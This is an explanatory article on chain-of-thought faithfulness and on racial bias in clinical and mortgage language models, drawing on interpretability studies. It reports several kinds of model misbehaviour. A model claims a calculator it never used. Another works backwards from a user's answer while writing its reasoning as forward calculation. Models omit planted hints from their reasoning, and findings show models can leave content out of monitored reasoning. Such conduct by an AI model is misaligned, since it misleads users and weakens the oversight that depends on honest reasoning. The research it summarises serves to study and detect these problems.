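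The model may have been unable to report the two paths. A July 2026 interpretability paper from Anthropic, listed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed, found that Claude can report on only a small set of its internal representations and that a much larger volume of processing happens automatically beneath them. If the addition features belong to that automatic processing, even a more honest model would be unable to describe them.

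In both examples the model gave its answer before its reasons, so the reasons can't have influenced the answer. The pre-eclampsia rationale was right about the main factor and the addition rationale was wrong, but a reader couldn't tell which was which from the wording.

### When the reasoning comes first

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so it can use that reasoning to reach the answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied three maths problems and found that the model does this in some cases but not others.

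For the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it would take the square root of 64, and the graph showed that it did. For the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't compute directly, it claimed to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation, so it was probably guessing.

In the third problem, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5. This time the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. The model had worked backwards from the user's answer, but wrote its reasons as if it had calculated the cosine first.

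Changing the user's suggested answer was a simple way to check whether the model's reasoning depended on it. In the cosine problem, the reasoning always ended at the number the user suggested, but in the square root problem, the model took the root of 64 to be 8 whatever the user said. A doctor could run a similar test by asking about the same patient with and without "I think it's her gallbladder" in the prompt. If the diagnosis changes to match the remark, the model's clinical reasoning deserves little trust.

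### Tests with planted hints

Researchers were running such checks at scale before anyone could trace a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku. The position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) reviews the best-known checks. Developers have since replaced the models that were tested.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for a new question where B was wrong. Across a set of tasks, such biases cut accuracy by as much as 36 per cent. The models' written reasoning contained detailed arguments for whichever option they had picked, but no mention of the position of the answers.

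Chen and colleagues did a more direct test in 2025. They put a hint into the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and checked whether the model acknowledged it in its reasoning. The models usually gave the hinted answer, often when they would have chosen a different one without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Both were reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

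The percentages depend heavily on the test. Chua and Evans, also in 2025, found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same training for reasoning. The training seems to have helped, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in one study and 59 per cent in another. Neither figure can serve as a general rate of honesty for DeepSeek-R1, let alone for a current model.

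Zaman and Srivastava object that tests of this kind can overstate the problem, since a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint leads a model to recheck a patient's liver results, and those results then lead it to diagnose pre-eclampsia. If the chain of thought discusses only the liver results, a hint test would count it as unfaithful, even though the steps it contains did produce the diagnosis.

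Barez and colleagues accept the caution but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. The disagreement matters less for a doctor than it may seem, because the doctor needs to know about a planted hint that changed the diagnosis whether or not the other steps were genuine. Even a high rate of acknowledgement wouldn't show that the model's written reasons are complete, because a model can mention the hint and still leave out something else.

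### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues set out four criteria and illustrate some of them with a right-angled triangle whose short sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the long side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm.

The first criterion is causal relevance, which means that each step must affect the answer. A step fails this criterion if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. In a similar test in 2023, Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12.

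Causal dependence requires the conclusion to come from the reasoning. If the prompt falsely states that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32 and the model answers 32 cm without mentioning that statement, its steps about the triangle are not the reason for its answer.

A chain of thought is complete if it includes every critical factor. It doesn't need to describe each internal computation, and a doctor wouldn't want it to. The model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is incomplete because it leaves out both paths that produced the answer.

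Soundness means that the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or the law. (The first section used "unsound" in a different sense.) It fits badly with the other criteria. A model that misdiagnoses a patient because of a logical error, and writes down that error, has described its reasoning faithfully. Barez and colleagues concede for this reason that soundness isn't strictly required, but a few lines later they call the four criteria jointly necessary. Soundness is better understood as a test of whether the reasoning is good, which a doctor also needs to know.

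Some people think an explanation can be useful without meeting this standard. A model might reach the right diagnosis because the patient resembles cases in its training data, and then justify it from textbook medicine. The doctor can check the textbook reasons against the patient, and if they hold up, the patient gets the right treatment. This is a good argument for using written reasons to check one answer, but a weaker one for using them to predict the next. If the next patient has unusual symptoms, resemblance to past cases may lead the model to the wrong diagnosis while the textbook reasons sound just as convincing.

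Doctors also give reasons that aren't the real ones. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people confidently misreport why they made a choice. Barez and colleagues answer that society checks human experts through records, licences and cross-examination. They add that researchers can inspect a model's activations, whereas nobody may freely inspect a person's thoughts. This access is less useful than it should be while the inspection works for only a quarter of prompts.

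### How many papers rely on written reasoning

To find out how common this reliance is, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 research papers about chain of thought, the latest from June 2025. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the papers into five levels based on extracts from each. The levels ranged from no claim about interpretability to a claim that a system is safe because its reasoning is visible. In 21.7 per cent of the papers, the central method or safety argument would fail if the written reasoning didn't reflect the model's computation.

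That figure is probably too high. A human annotator classified 100 randomly chosen papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and did not find this kind of reliance in ten that GPT-4o had marked as having it. At its usual rate, GPT-4o would have marked about 22 of the 100, so the annotator may have disagreed with nearly half of its positive labels. The true share could be nearer 12 per cent, unless GPT-4o also missed papers that do rely on chain of thought.

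The medical figure is higher, at 14 of 35 papers, or 40 per cent. The labels had extra automated and manual checks, so they should be more reliable. But with only 35 papers, the share in a larger collection could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 56 per cent. The papers also describe research, not products used in hospitals. One typical system estimates the likelihood of lung cancer from a chest scan and writes out steps for a clinician to read. If those steps sound plausible but don't reflect how the system made its estimate, the clinician has a second opinion on the scan but doesn't know why the system gave it.

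### More work without visible reasoning

The best argument for reading a chain of thought is that some problems are too hard to solve without one. A person can add 36 and 59 mentally but needs paper for a long multiplication, and the numbers on the paper are part of the calculation. Similarly, a model that can't reach an answer in one pass has to write intermediate results and use them. The text is then a cause of the answer, so an observer can learn something from it about how the model reached the answer.

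Even then, the steps may be poor. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models on grade-school maths, where a program can verify each step, and found that correct answers often came with invalid reasoning. This happened more on harder problems, and it happened even though the models were under no pressure to hide anything. A correct diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning written above it is valid. The finding doesn't prove that the models ignored what they wrote, because an invalid step can still influence the answer.

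The argument from difficulty also covers fewer problems as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not how long the models took.

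AISI did not test diagnosis this way, so the size of the change may not carry over to medicine. But Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, got from symptoms to pre-eclampsia to a follow-up question without writing anything in between. A current model can presumably do the same for much harder cases. It might still write several paragraphs of clinical reasoning before its answer, but a reader would have less reason to assume it needed them to reach the answer.

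AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as one of several properties that are weakening. In the full report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some have weakened faster than they expected. They also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still made mistakes when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed to leave content out, the test shows that they can do so but doesn't measure how often they do it in ordinary use.

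The main cause seems to be ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models solve more problems without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. draganover (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with text prediction and asks every leading laboratory to publish its figures. Developers are unlikely to give up better prediction to keep reasoning readable, but they could at least report the loss, and they face some pressure to do so. Safety researchers said in September that Astra reasons less in visible text, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's own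 chief scientist was among those who asked developers, in a 2025 paper, to disclose such changes.

Training can also make a model's behaviour easier to predict from its chain of thought. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewards a model for putting as much information about its output as possible into its chain of thought. This improved predictability on three safety benchmarks and restored much of the predictability that other training had damaged. But a chain of thought that lists the textbook signs of pre-eclampsia makes the diagnosis easy to predict even if the model reached it from the word "pregnant" alone.

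Many doctors will never see the chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes what developers made available in May 2026. OpenAI supplied only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, but some of its models, including Fable and Mythos, left the reasoning out by default. A doctor who uses an app built on one of these models may get a summary written by another model, or just the answer.

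## Race in hospital notes

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case came in 32 versions with the same clinical details but a different patient background. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations, about six per model for each version. Mount Sinai's summary, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), reports that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

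Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) note in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* that the models also recommended invasive procedures or mental health evaluations more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+.

### Smaller differences in newer audits

Later tests have mostly found less racial bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain. They varied the patient's race and sex, by stating them or by changing the name, and compared each patient with a white man who had the same symptoms. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after they corrected for the total number. When they corrected for each model separately, a few were significant, and those favoured Black patients.

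*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) reported ten significant racial differences in how accurately three models diagnosed 286 radiology cases. However, the study made 216 racial comparisons without correcting for the number. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 11 would look significant by chance even if race made no difference to accuracy.

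Models also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews cite a study in which six models did this in 2.5 to 23.7 per cent of repeated runs. If changing the race in a prompt alters fewer answers than rerunning the prompt unchanged, there is no reason to attribute those changes to race.

These results don't prove that the bias has gone. In the first part of their study, Young and Matthews couldn't rule out racial differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's health assistant underestimated the urgency of 17.0 per cent of cases with Black patients and 14.3 per cent with white patients. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from 8 percentage points in favour of Black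 patients to 14 points against them. Saravi and colleagues found systematic shifts in ratings when they added a patient's race to 705 dental X-rays, though every shift was smaller than 6 per cent of one step on the rating scale.

All of these audits compare outputs, so they can't show whether a model has inferred a patient's race from a note that never states it, or what else the model associates with that race. Researchers have to look at the activations to find that out.

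### Reading features in medical text

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, studied the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, Google's open-weight model. They used existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that represent the activations of a middle layer as about 16,000 features.

The website Neuronpedia already described each feature, but some descriptions were wrong for hospital text. One feature of the smaller model was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". In discharge summaries, the reports doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, it responded to replacements of heart valves and tubes. Another feature, supposedly about building highways, responded to words such as "bypass" in notes about blood flow.

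The original labels weren't careless. Neuronpedia's examples for the first feature include discussions of hard drives that need replacing, and "replacement" would probably have covered both uses. But a label describes the texts the labeller happened to look at. An auditor who searched the old labels for heart surgery would have missed this feature, and one who saw the feature influence a diagnosis might have dismissed it as an error.

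Ahsan and Wallace had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, write new labels for the features. For each feature, they gave it ten passages from discharge summaries that activated the feature strongly and ten that didn't activate it. The new labels fit the medical text better but still needed checking. One feature was labeled "Russian ethnicity", but a manual check showed that it activated for any ethnicity.

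### One feature that predicts race

To find the features most closely related to race, Ahsan and Wallace took discharge summaries, one per patient, for adults who had reported their race as Black or white. They ran each summary through the model and recorded the highest strength each feature reached in the text, which gave about 16,000 numbers per summary. They then trained a probe to predict the patient's race from these numbers, with a penalty that pushed most of the probe's weights to zero.

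The feature for the term "African-American" had the most weight in both models. Only 4.3 per cent of the summaries mentioned race, yet this feature alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the feature is stronger in a randomly chosen Black patient's summary than in a randomly chosen white patient's, with a tie counting as half. If the feature's strengths were 8, 5 and 2 for three Black patients and 6, 3 and 1 for three white patients, the 8 would be higher than all three white patients' values, the 5 higher than two and the 2 higher than one. That is six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC would be 6/9, or 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. At 0.63, the feature ranks 37 pairs in every 100 the wrong way round, so it is weak evidence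 of any one patient's race.

Although only 4.3 per cent of summaries mention race, the scores don't show by themselves that the feature picks up anything beyond the words "Black" and "African-American". If every mention was in a Black patient's summary and half the patients were Black, a feature that responded only to those mentions would score about 0.54. If one patient in ten was Black, it could score about 0.72.

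The passages that activated it most strongly do show this. Some were about premature labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure that begins in pregnancy), which are more common among Black patients in the United States. Others were about cocaine use, gunshot wounds, prison and fights with the police. The 9B model and gpt-oss-20b, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, had similar features.

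A model's associations don't always match the hospital notes it was trained on. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) examined ClinicalBERT, a small older model trained on notes from the same hospital. The word "refused" was about twice as frequent in Black patients' notes as in white patients' notes, yet the model gave it a lower probability in a sentence about a Black woman than in the same sentence about a white man. Of 32 significant associations in the model, 21 went in the opposite direction from the word counts.

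Soetan concludes that the model generated most of the bias itself. The bias may instead have come from the general text used to train BERT, the model that was later trained on hospital notes to make ClinicalBERT. The notes seldom state race, so they gave ClinicalBERT few examples of which words go with which group.

### Steering a patient's race

The feature's response to violent events doesn't show that it affects the model's judgement. Ahsan and Wallace tested this by steering. They gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The model had to write the patient's race on the first line, then answer yes or no and give its reasoning. During the run, they strengthened the race feature:

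new strength = old strength + α × strength of the most active feature

α was 0.03 for the 2B model and 0.06 for the 9B model. If the most active feature had a strength of 200, the 2B model's race feature would increase in strength by 6.

| | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share judged at risk, Black feature | +0.51 | +0.80 |
| Change in share judged at risk, white feature | −0.01 | +0.09 |
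| Outputs that stated the patient was Black, Black feature | 100% | 78% |
| Outputs that stated the patient was white, white feature | 80% | 100% |

The share of patients that the 9B model classified as at risk rose by 80 percentage points. In one case, before steering, the 2B model wrote that the note didn't mention race and answered no. After steering, it wrote "African American" and answered yes, citing the patient's stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

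When Ahsan and Wallace searched for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial", they found no mention of race in either model's reasoning apart from the line that the prompt required. The tests with planted hints showed the same kind of omission, but here the missing factor is one that a clinician would particularly want to know about. A clinician who read only the reasons would have found an ordinary psychiatric justification.

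Ahsan and Wallace chose α on a separate set of 100 summaries, looking for a high share of yes answers without a loss of fluency. The 51 and 80 points are therefore not estimates of how much a patient's race normally changes these models' answers.

The feature responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police as well as to race, so strengthening it may have added two pieces of information, that the patient was Black and that the patient was involved in violence. Involvement in violence would be some reason to predict belligerence. The result is still worrying because the two ideas share a feature, but it doesn't show that the word "Black" in a note would have had a similar effect.

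The comparison with white patients is imperfect too. In the middle layers, Ahsan and Wallace found only features that responded to any use of "white", including "white blood cell". They had to take the features for white patients from later layers and, in the 9B model, use an α of 0.9.

### Repairing invented patients

If the race feature causes biased outputs, removing it might reduce the bias. Ahsan and Wallace first tested this on a simple task, having the model invent a short description of a patient with a given condition, as a teacher might want for a class. They generated 500 descriptions for each condition and counted how many of the patients were Black. They repeated the test with an instruction to avoid stereotypes, and again with the feature set to zero.

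| Condition | Model | Unchanged | With instruction | With ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation did better than the instruction each time. But a lower figure isn't always better, because the right figure depends on what the descriptions are for. For example, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 made the patient Black in 97 per cent of its cases of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) puts the true share among adults in the United States at about 38 per cent. Students who learned from GPT-4's cases might overlook the disease in everyone else. Cases with no Black patients would mislead students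 in the opposite direction.

*First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (Xing and Gouliev, 2026) compared five models with real US figures for the racial distribution of patients. All five departed from those figures, and GPT-4.1 departed least.

### When equal rates are the wrong goal

The same difficulty arises when a model assesses real patients. One common definition of fairness, demographic parity, requires a model to answer yes equally often for every group:

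P(yes | Black) = P(yes | white)

Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of patients in each group. If a condition affects 80 of 1,000 Black patients and 40 of 1,000 white patients, a perfect model would fail this test because it would flag 8 per cent of the Black patients and 4 per cent of the white patients. To pass with the same 120 flags, it would have to flag 60 people in each group, missing at least 20 Black patients who have the condition and wrongly flagging at least 20 white patients who don't. Ahsan and Wallace reject demographic parity as a goal in medicine because it can force a model to ignore relevant clinical facts that are associated with race.

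Another definition, equalised odds, requires the model to find the same share of sick patients in each group and wrongly flag the same share of healthy ones. A perfect model passes this test, but the test needs reliable records of who was sick, and those records may be unfair. Saravi and colleagues describe a widely used US algorithm that identified too few Black patients for extra care because it measured need by past spending. Black patients had less access to care, so the hospital system had spent less on them. An auditor who relied on the same spending data would have missed the problem.

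A paired test shows only whether the stated race changes the answer for one patient, and sometimes a change could be reasonable. Fibroids are more common among Black women, and a doctor who knows nothing else about a patient might take that into account. But Ahsan and Wallace asked the models whether a detailed note about a particular patient contained evidence of a condition, and general prevalence shouldn't matter much to that question. It matters even less for pain relief, because every patient they included from Q-Pain, a set of medical scenarios, should receive medication.

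### Weak repairs on real notes

For these more realistic tasks, Ahsan and Wallace made two versions of each case, one with "African-American" added and one with "white". They then compared the model's margin in favour of "yes" between the two versions.

The margin differed by race in all five combinations of task and model. It was higher for Black patients by 0.15 for questions about cocaine abuse, 0.18 for gestational hypertension and 0.51 for fibroids. For pain relief, it was 0.17 higher for Black patients in the 2B model and 0.20 higher for white patients in the 9B model. If yes and no were equally likely initially, a difference of 0.51 would raise the probability of yes from 50 to about 62 per cent, and 0.15 would raise it to about 54. These questions differ from the one about belligerence, but the results suggest that stating a patient's race in a note has a much smaller effect than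 steering.

Ablation, which had worked on the invented patients, barely helped here. Ahsan and Wallace removed every feature they could find related to race or ethnicity, seven in one model and nine in the other. The racial gap stayed the same in three of the five cases and shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension. Removing the features from five layers at once did not help more.

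Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five cases. In the fifth, cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected, making the model more likely to answer yes for white patients. An instruction also takes far fewer resources than an SAE, and a hospital can use it with a closed model.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that when a model processes a long note, race is spread more widely through its activations and mixed with medical concepts. If the model's representation of high blood pressure also contains information about a patient's race, removing that information could damage its judgement about blood pressure. An auditor would also have to decide whether each active medical feature was really standing in for race, which is the kind of guesswork SAEs were meant to avoid. Neutralising whole race and gender directions instead of individual SAE features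 worked better in the hiring experiments in the first section, so the failure may be partly specific to SAEs.

### Copying race from another sentence

Ahsan and colleagues had earlier found signs that race is spread out, using activation patching, which needs no SAE. This method copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. They tested OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model that made 98 per cent of the sarcoidosis patients it described women. They ran it on the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the output of one layer's MLP block for the word "Male". Then they asked the model to describe a patient with sarcoidosis and replaced the block's output for the last part of the disease's name with the saved output.

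They scored each patch by how much of the possible change it achieved:

rewrite score = (new probability of "Male" − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

If a patch raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.51, the score would be 0.49/0.98, or 0.5. Scores were highest in the middle of the network, at layer 18. When the researchers doubled the copied numbers there, every generated patient was male, and the text stayed fluent.

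Gender was so concentrated in that layer that the source text didn't have to mention it. Activations from the word "prostate" changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people such as nurses and secretaries.

Race was harder to change than gender. Patches had an effect in an early layer and in several middle ones, but no single-layer patch changed the patient's race as reliably as patching layer 18 changed gender. Patching eleven neighbouring layers at once worked better. This fits the weak ablation results in Gemma-2, where removing a few features from one layer would leave the information in others, but the models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

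Ahsan and colleagues also patched race into summaries of 1,000 women with anxiety and asked the model whether each was at risk of depression. It answered yes 8.25 percentage points more often when the patched race was Black than when it was white. When the prompt stated the patient's race instead, the difference was 4.3 points. The patched result varied considerably across four wordings of the question, so the gap between 8.25 and 4.3 may not be meaningful. Still, it is another reason not to treat the effect of an internal intervention as a measure of how large the bias is in ordinary use.

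### Languages and countries as clues

Deleting race from the notes wouldn't necessarily hide it from a model, since other details can reveal it. In *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), Hu, Li and Gao studied notes that imply a patient's background by mentioning a language or country, such as a request for a Spanish interpreter. They used three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained separate probes on direct statements of race and on indirect clues.

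The two kinds of probe identified partly different units inside the models. For Black patients, probes based on direct statements identified units associated with words such as "African" and "Black", while those based on indirect clues identified units for places such as Haiti and the Caribbean. An auditor who removed only the first group would leave much of the second in place.

Hu and colleagues then asked the models to guess each patient's race from indirect clues alone. Llama-3.1-8B classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. This may be partly because Russian was the most common language among the white patients in these notes, but the other two models made far fewer such mistakes with the same notes.

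The researchers tried to correct the wrong guesses by reversing and amplifying the units linked to the mistaken race. Changing the units for direct statements removed the usual mistake in all three models. At the mildest setting, between 75 and 100 per cent of the wrong guesses became correct. However, the models had only three options, so with "Asian" ruled out, a random choice between the other two would be right half the time. Changing the units for indirect clues left some of the mistakes in place, even in Llama, where the indirect units for Asian patients had been more active than the direct ones.

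Hospitals do not need a model to guess a patient's race, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same units affect diagnosis or treatment.

### Small models and one hospital

These experiments on model internals used models from 2024 with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are newer and much more capable. Ahsan and Wallace's check of gpt-oss-20b suggests that the association between race and crime isn't limited to the smallest models, but they didn't steer that model. All three studies also took their hospital notes from the same medical centre in Boston. Notes from elsewhere might mention a Polish or Vietnamese interpreter, and different clues would reveal a patient's background.

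Young and Matthews point out that hospitals increasingly run open-weight models on their own computers, for privacy and to save money. This makes the models' size less of a drawback. A hospital that runs its own model can inspect the model's features as well as test its answers. It would need to test the exact configuration it uses, because in Young and Matthews' audit the share of responses that gave the same white male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6 to 93 per cent, depending on the model and its settings.

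## Mortgage decisions that look fair from outside

US fair-housing enforcement has traditionally relied on paired tests, according to *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026). In these tests, buyers with similar finances but different races approach the same agent, and the tester compares the homes the agent recommends to each.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications and made six versions of each, combining three credit scores with the label "Black" or "White". GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. For a Black applicant with a fairly low credit score and an average loan, the extra interest came to about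 $35,700 over 30 years.

Replacing the label with names that people associate with one race shrank the approval gap to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.10. In the version with labels, telling the model to use no bias closed the approval gap and cut the interest gap to 0.14. The instruction also lowered the rates the model suggested for White applicants by about 0.11 points, so it changed more than the treatment of race.

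How unfair a model looked depended on which output the researchers measured. The smaller Llama 3 model approved every application, so its approvals showed no racial gap, but it still suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every request about White applicants but only 74 per cent of those about Black applicants.

Those models are now several generations old. The newer mortgage study from the first section, by Tripathy and Buckmann, found no gap in a model's decisions and then looked for one inside the model. Both work at the Bank of England, but the views in the study are their own.

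### Fifteen hundred pairs with equal outcomes

Tripathy and Buckmann used Gemma-3-12B to assess 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. They differed only in the applicant's name, which came from a list of 15 Black-associated names or a list of 15 White-associated names.

The model approved 27.27 per cent of applications with White-associated names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black-associated names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions. The model approved only the applicant with the White-associated name in 12 of them and only the applicant with the Black-associated name in ten, a split that could easily arise by chance. The true gap could be from about 0.5 percentage points in favour of Black applicants to 0.75 points against them. A gap as large as the 1.3 points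 from 2024 is therefore unlikely for this model and prompt.

Equal approval rates could miss a small effect from a name, because a name can change the decision only in a close case. Many of these cases weren't close, since the model seldom approved anyone with a credit score below about 600. But Tripathy and Buckmann also compared the model's margin in favour of approval, which would show an effect too small to change a decision, and found no meaningful difference.

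A bank is unlikely to let Gemma make such decisions alone. Conventional models still tend to predict credit risk better from a fixed set of numbers, while LLMs are more attractive for reading documents and letters. The short application is useful for an experiment because the researchers can control everything in it.

### One application, step by step

The model's decision follows a simple rule:

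approve if score for "A" > score for "B"

In other words, it approves when the margin is positive.

To see how the name changes the model's internal computation, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each application and averaged the differences across all pairs:

μ = average of (activation with Black-associated name − activation with White-associated name)

This gives one mean difference vector, μ, for each layer. They then used it for steering:

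new activation = old activation + d × α × μ

Here d is +1 to push towards the Black-associated average and −1 to push towards the White-associated one, and α sets the strength of the push.

In the first section's toy model, each activation had three numbers, and the margin was their sum. Suppose an application with a White-associated name has the activation (0.60, 0.50, −0.20), and the same application with a Black-associated name has (0.61, 0.47, −0.21). The margins are 0.90 and 0.87, so the model approves both.

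The difference for this pair is (0.01, −0.03, −0.01). If two other pairs have differences of (−0.01, −0.02, 0) and (0, −0.01, −0.02), the average of the three is μ = (0, −0.02, −0.01). Pushing the White-associated version towards the Black-associated average gives:

| Strength α | New activation | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.50, −0.20) | 0.90 | Approve |
| 1 | (0.60, 0.48, −0.21) | 0.87 | Approve |
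| 20 | (0.60, 0.10, −0.40) | 0.30 | Approve |
| 40 | (0.60, −0.30, −0.60) | −0.30 | Deny |

A strength of 1 adds the average difference between the groups, which is roughly what changing the name does. In this example, the decision changes only when the added amount is more than 30 times as large. Tripathy and Buckmann used strengths from 5 to 40.

### A difference that grows through the layers

In Gemma, the length of μ rose from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the final layer. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies information about race, learns to ignore it, and removes most of it just before answering.

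μ was about 1 per cent as large as a typical activation both at layer 24, where the difference begins to grow, and at layer 46, near its peak. Most of the growth between those layers therefore seems to come from activations getting larger in general. The drop at the end could also be due to scale, because models of this kind rescale their activations just before scoring the tokens, and any measurement made after that step would show a smaller difference.

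For the steering test, the researchers took 100 pairs, in which Gemma had approved 32 of the applicants with White-associated names. For these 32, they pushed Gemma's activations towards the average for Black-associated names, one layer at a time. A push of strength 40 turned almost all the approvals into denials in layers 18 to 24, but had little effect in early or late layers.

Steering hardly ever turned a denial into an approval, but in the toy model, subtracting μ raises every applicant's margin. There, a push of 40 towards the White-associated average would raise a denied applicant's margin from −0.5 to 0.7, which is enough for approval. In Gemma's later layers, the race difference evidently doesn't act as a simple penalty that a push can add or remove.

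One possible explanation is that Gemma denies applications when something disturbs its computation. It already denied nearly three-quarters of them before any intervention. If disturbance were the whole explanation, pushing approved Black applicants towards the White-associated average should also produce denials. Tripathy and Buckmann report a much weaker effect in that direction, but they are inconsistent about whether this test started with approvals or denials.

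The researchers repeated the work on two other open-weight models, and both gave equal outcomes to the two sets of names. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best on applicants with Black-associated names, the opposite of Gemma, and it worked best in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering did not reliably reverse decisions. An auditor therefore can't assume that the direction found in one model will apply to another.

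### Cross-layer steering and placebo tests

Steering had little effect in Gemma's late layers, so the large difference there might have been noise. Tripathy and Buckmann tested this with cross-layer steering, adding μ from layers 40 to 46 at layer 24, where the model was sensitive to steering. Noise should have had no systematic effect on decisions, but μ from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10 and worked better than layer 24's own μ.

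This is good evidence that the late difference still carries something the model can use. It is weaker evidence that the later layers made the signal more effective, because the late vectors are longer. If layer 46's μ is five times as long as layer 24's, a strength of 10 gives as large a push as a strength of 50 with the shorter vector. The late difference also contains the earlier one, since each layer adds its results to what was already there, so some of the effect may come from the part already present at layer 24.

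The placebo tests used pairs of names from the same racial group. Even two White-associated names produce slightly different activations. If any difference between names could reverse decisions, the result would have little to do with race. The vectors from these pairs were much shorter and much less effective at reversing decisions.

That makes it unlikely that the results come from ordinary variation between names. But a shorter vector gives a smaller push at the same strength, so the placebo vectors may have failed partly because they were shorter. A stricter test would scale them to the length of the race vector before comparing effects, and would also try random vectors of that length.

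### A push forty times the usual size

At layer 24, μ is about 1 per cent of the size of the activation, so a strength of 40 adds a vector about 40 per cent as large as the activation. No applicant's name would change the activation that much. The reversals therefore show what Gemma does in a state it probably never reaches in ordinary use.

The researchers checked for one kind of breakdown by adding up the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B". In Llama, the total fell below 0.5 at the layers where steering had an effect, so the model was no longer clearly answering the question. They thought the model's size might be the cause and did not take the result as proof that it resists steering. This check cannot detect a model that still chooses between "A" and "B" but no longer judges the application properly.

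The near-complete reversal is a reason for suspicion, because even the strongest of the 32 applicants lost their approvals, whereas a modest prejudice would change the close cases first. If the steered model still gave higher margins to applicants with higher credit scores, that would suggest it was still weighing their finances. If not, the steering had probably overwhelmed the financial information.

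### No race feature in the sparse autoencoders

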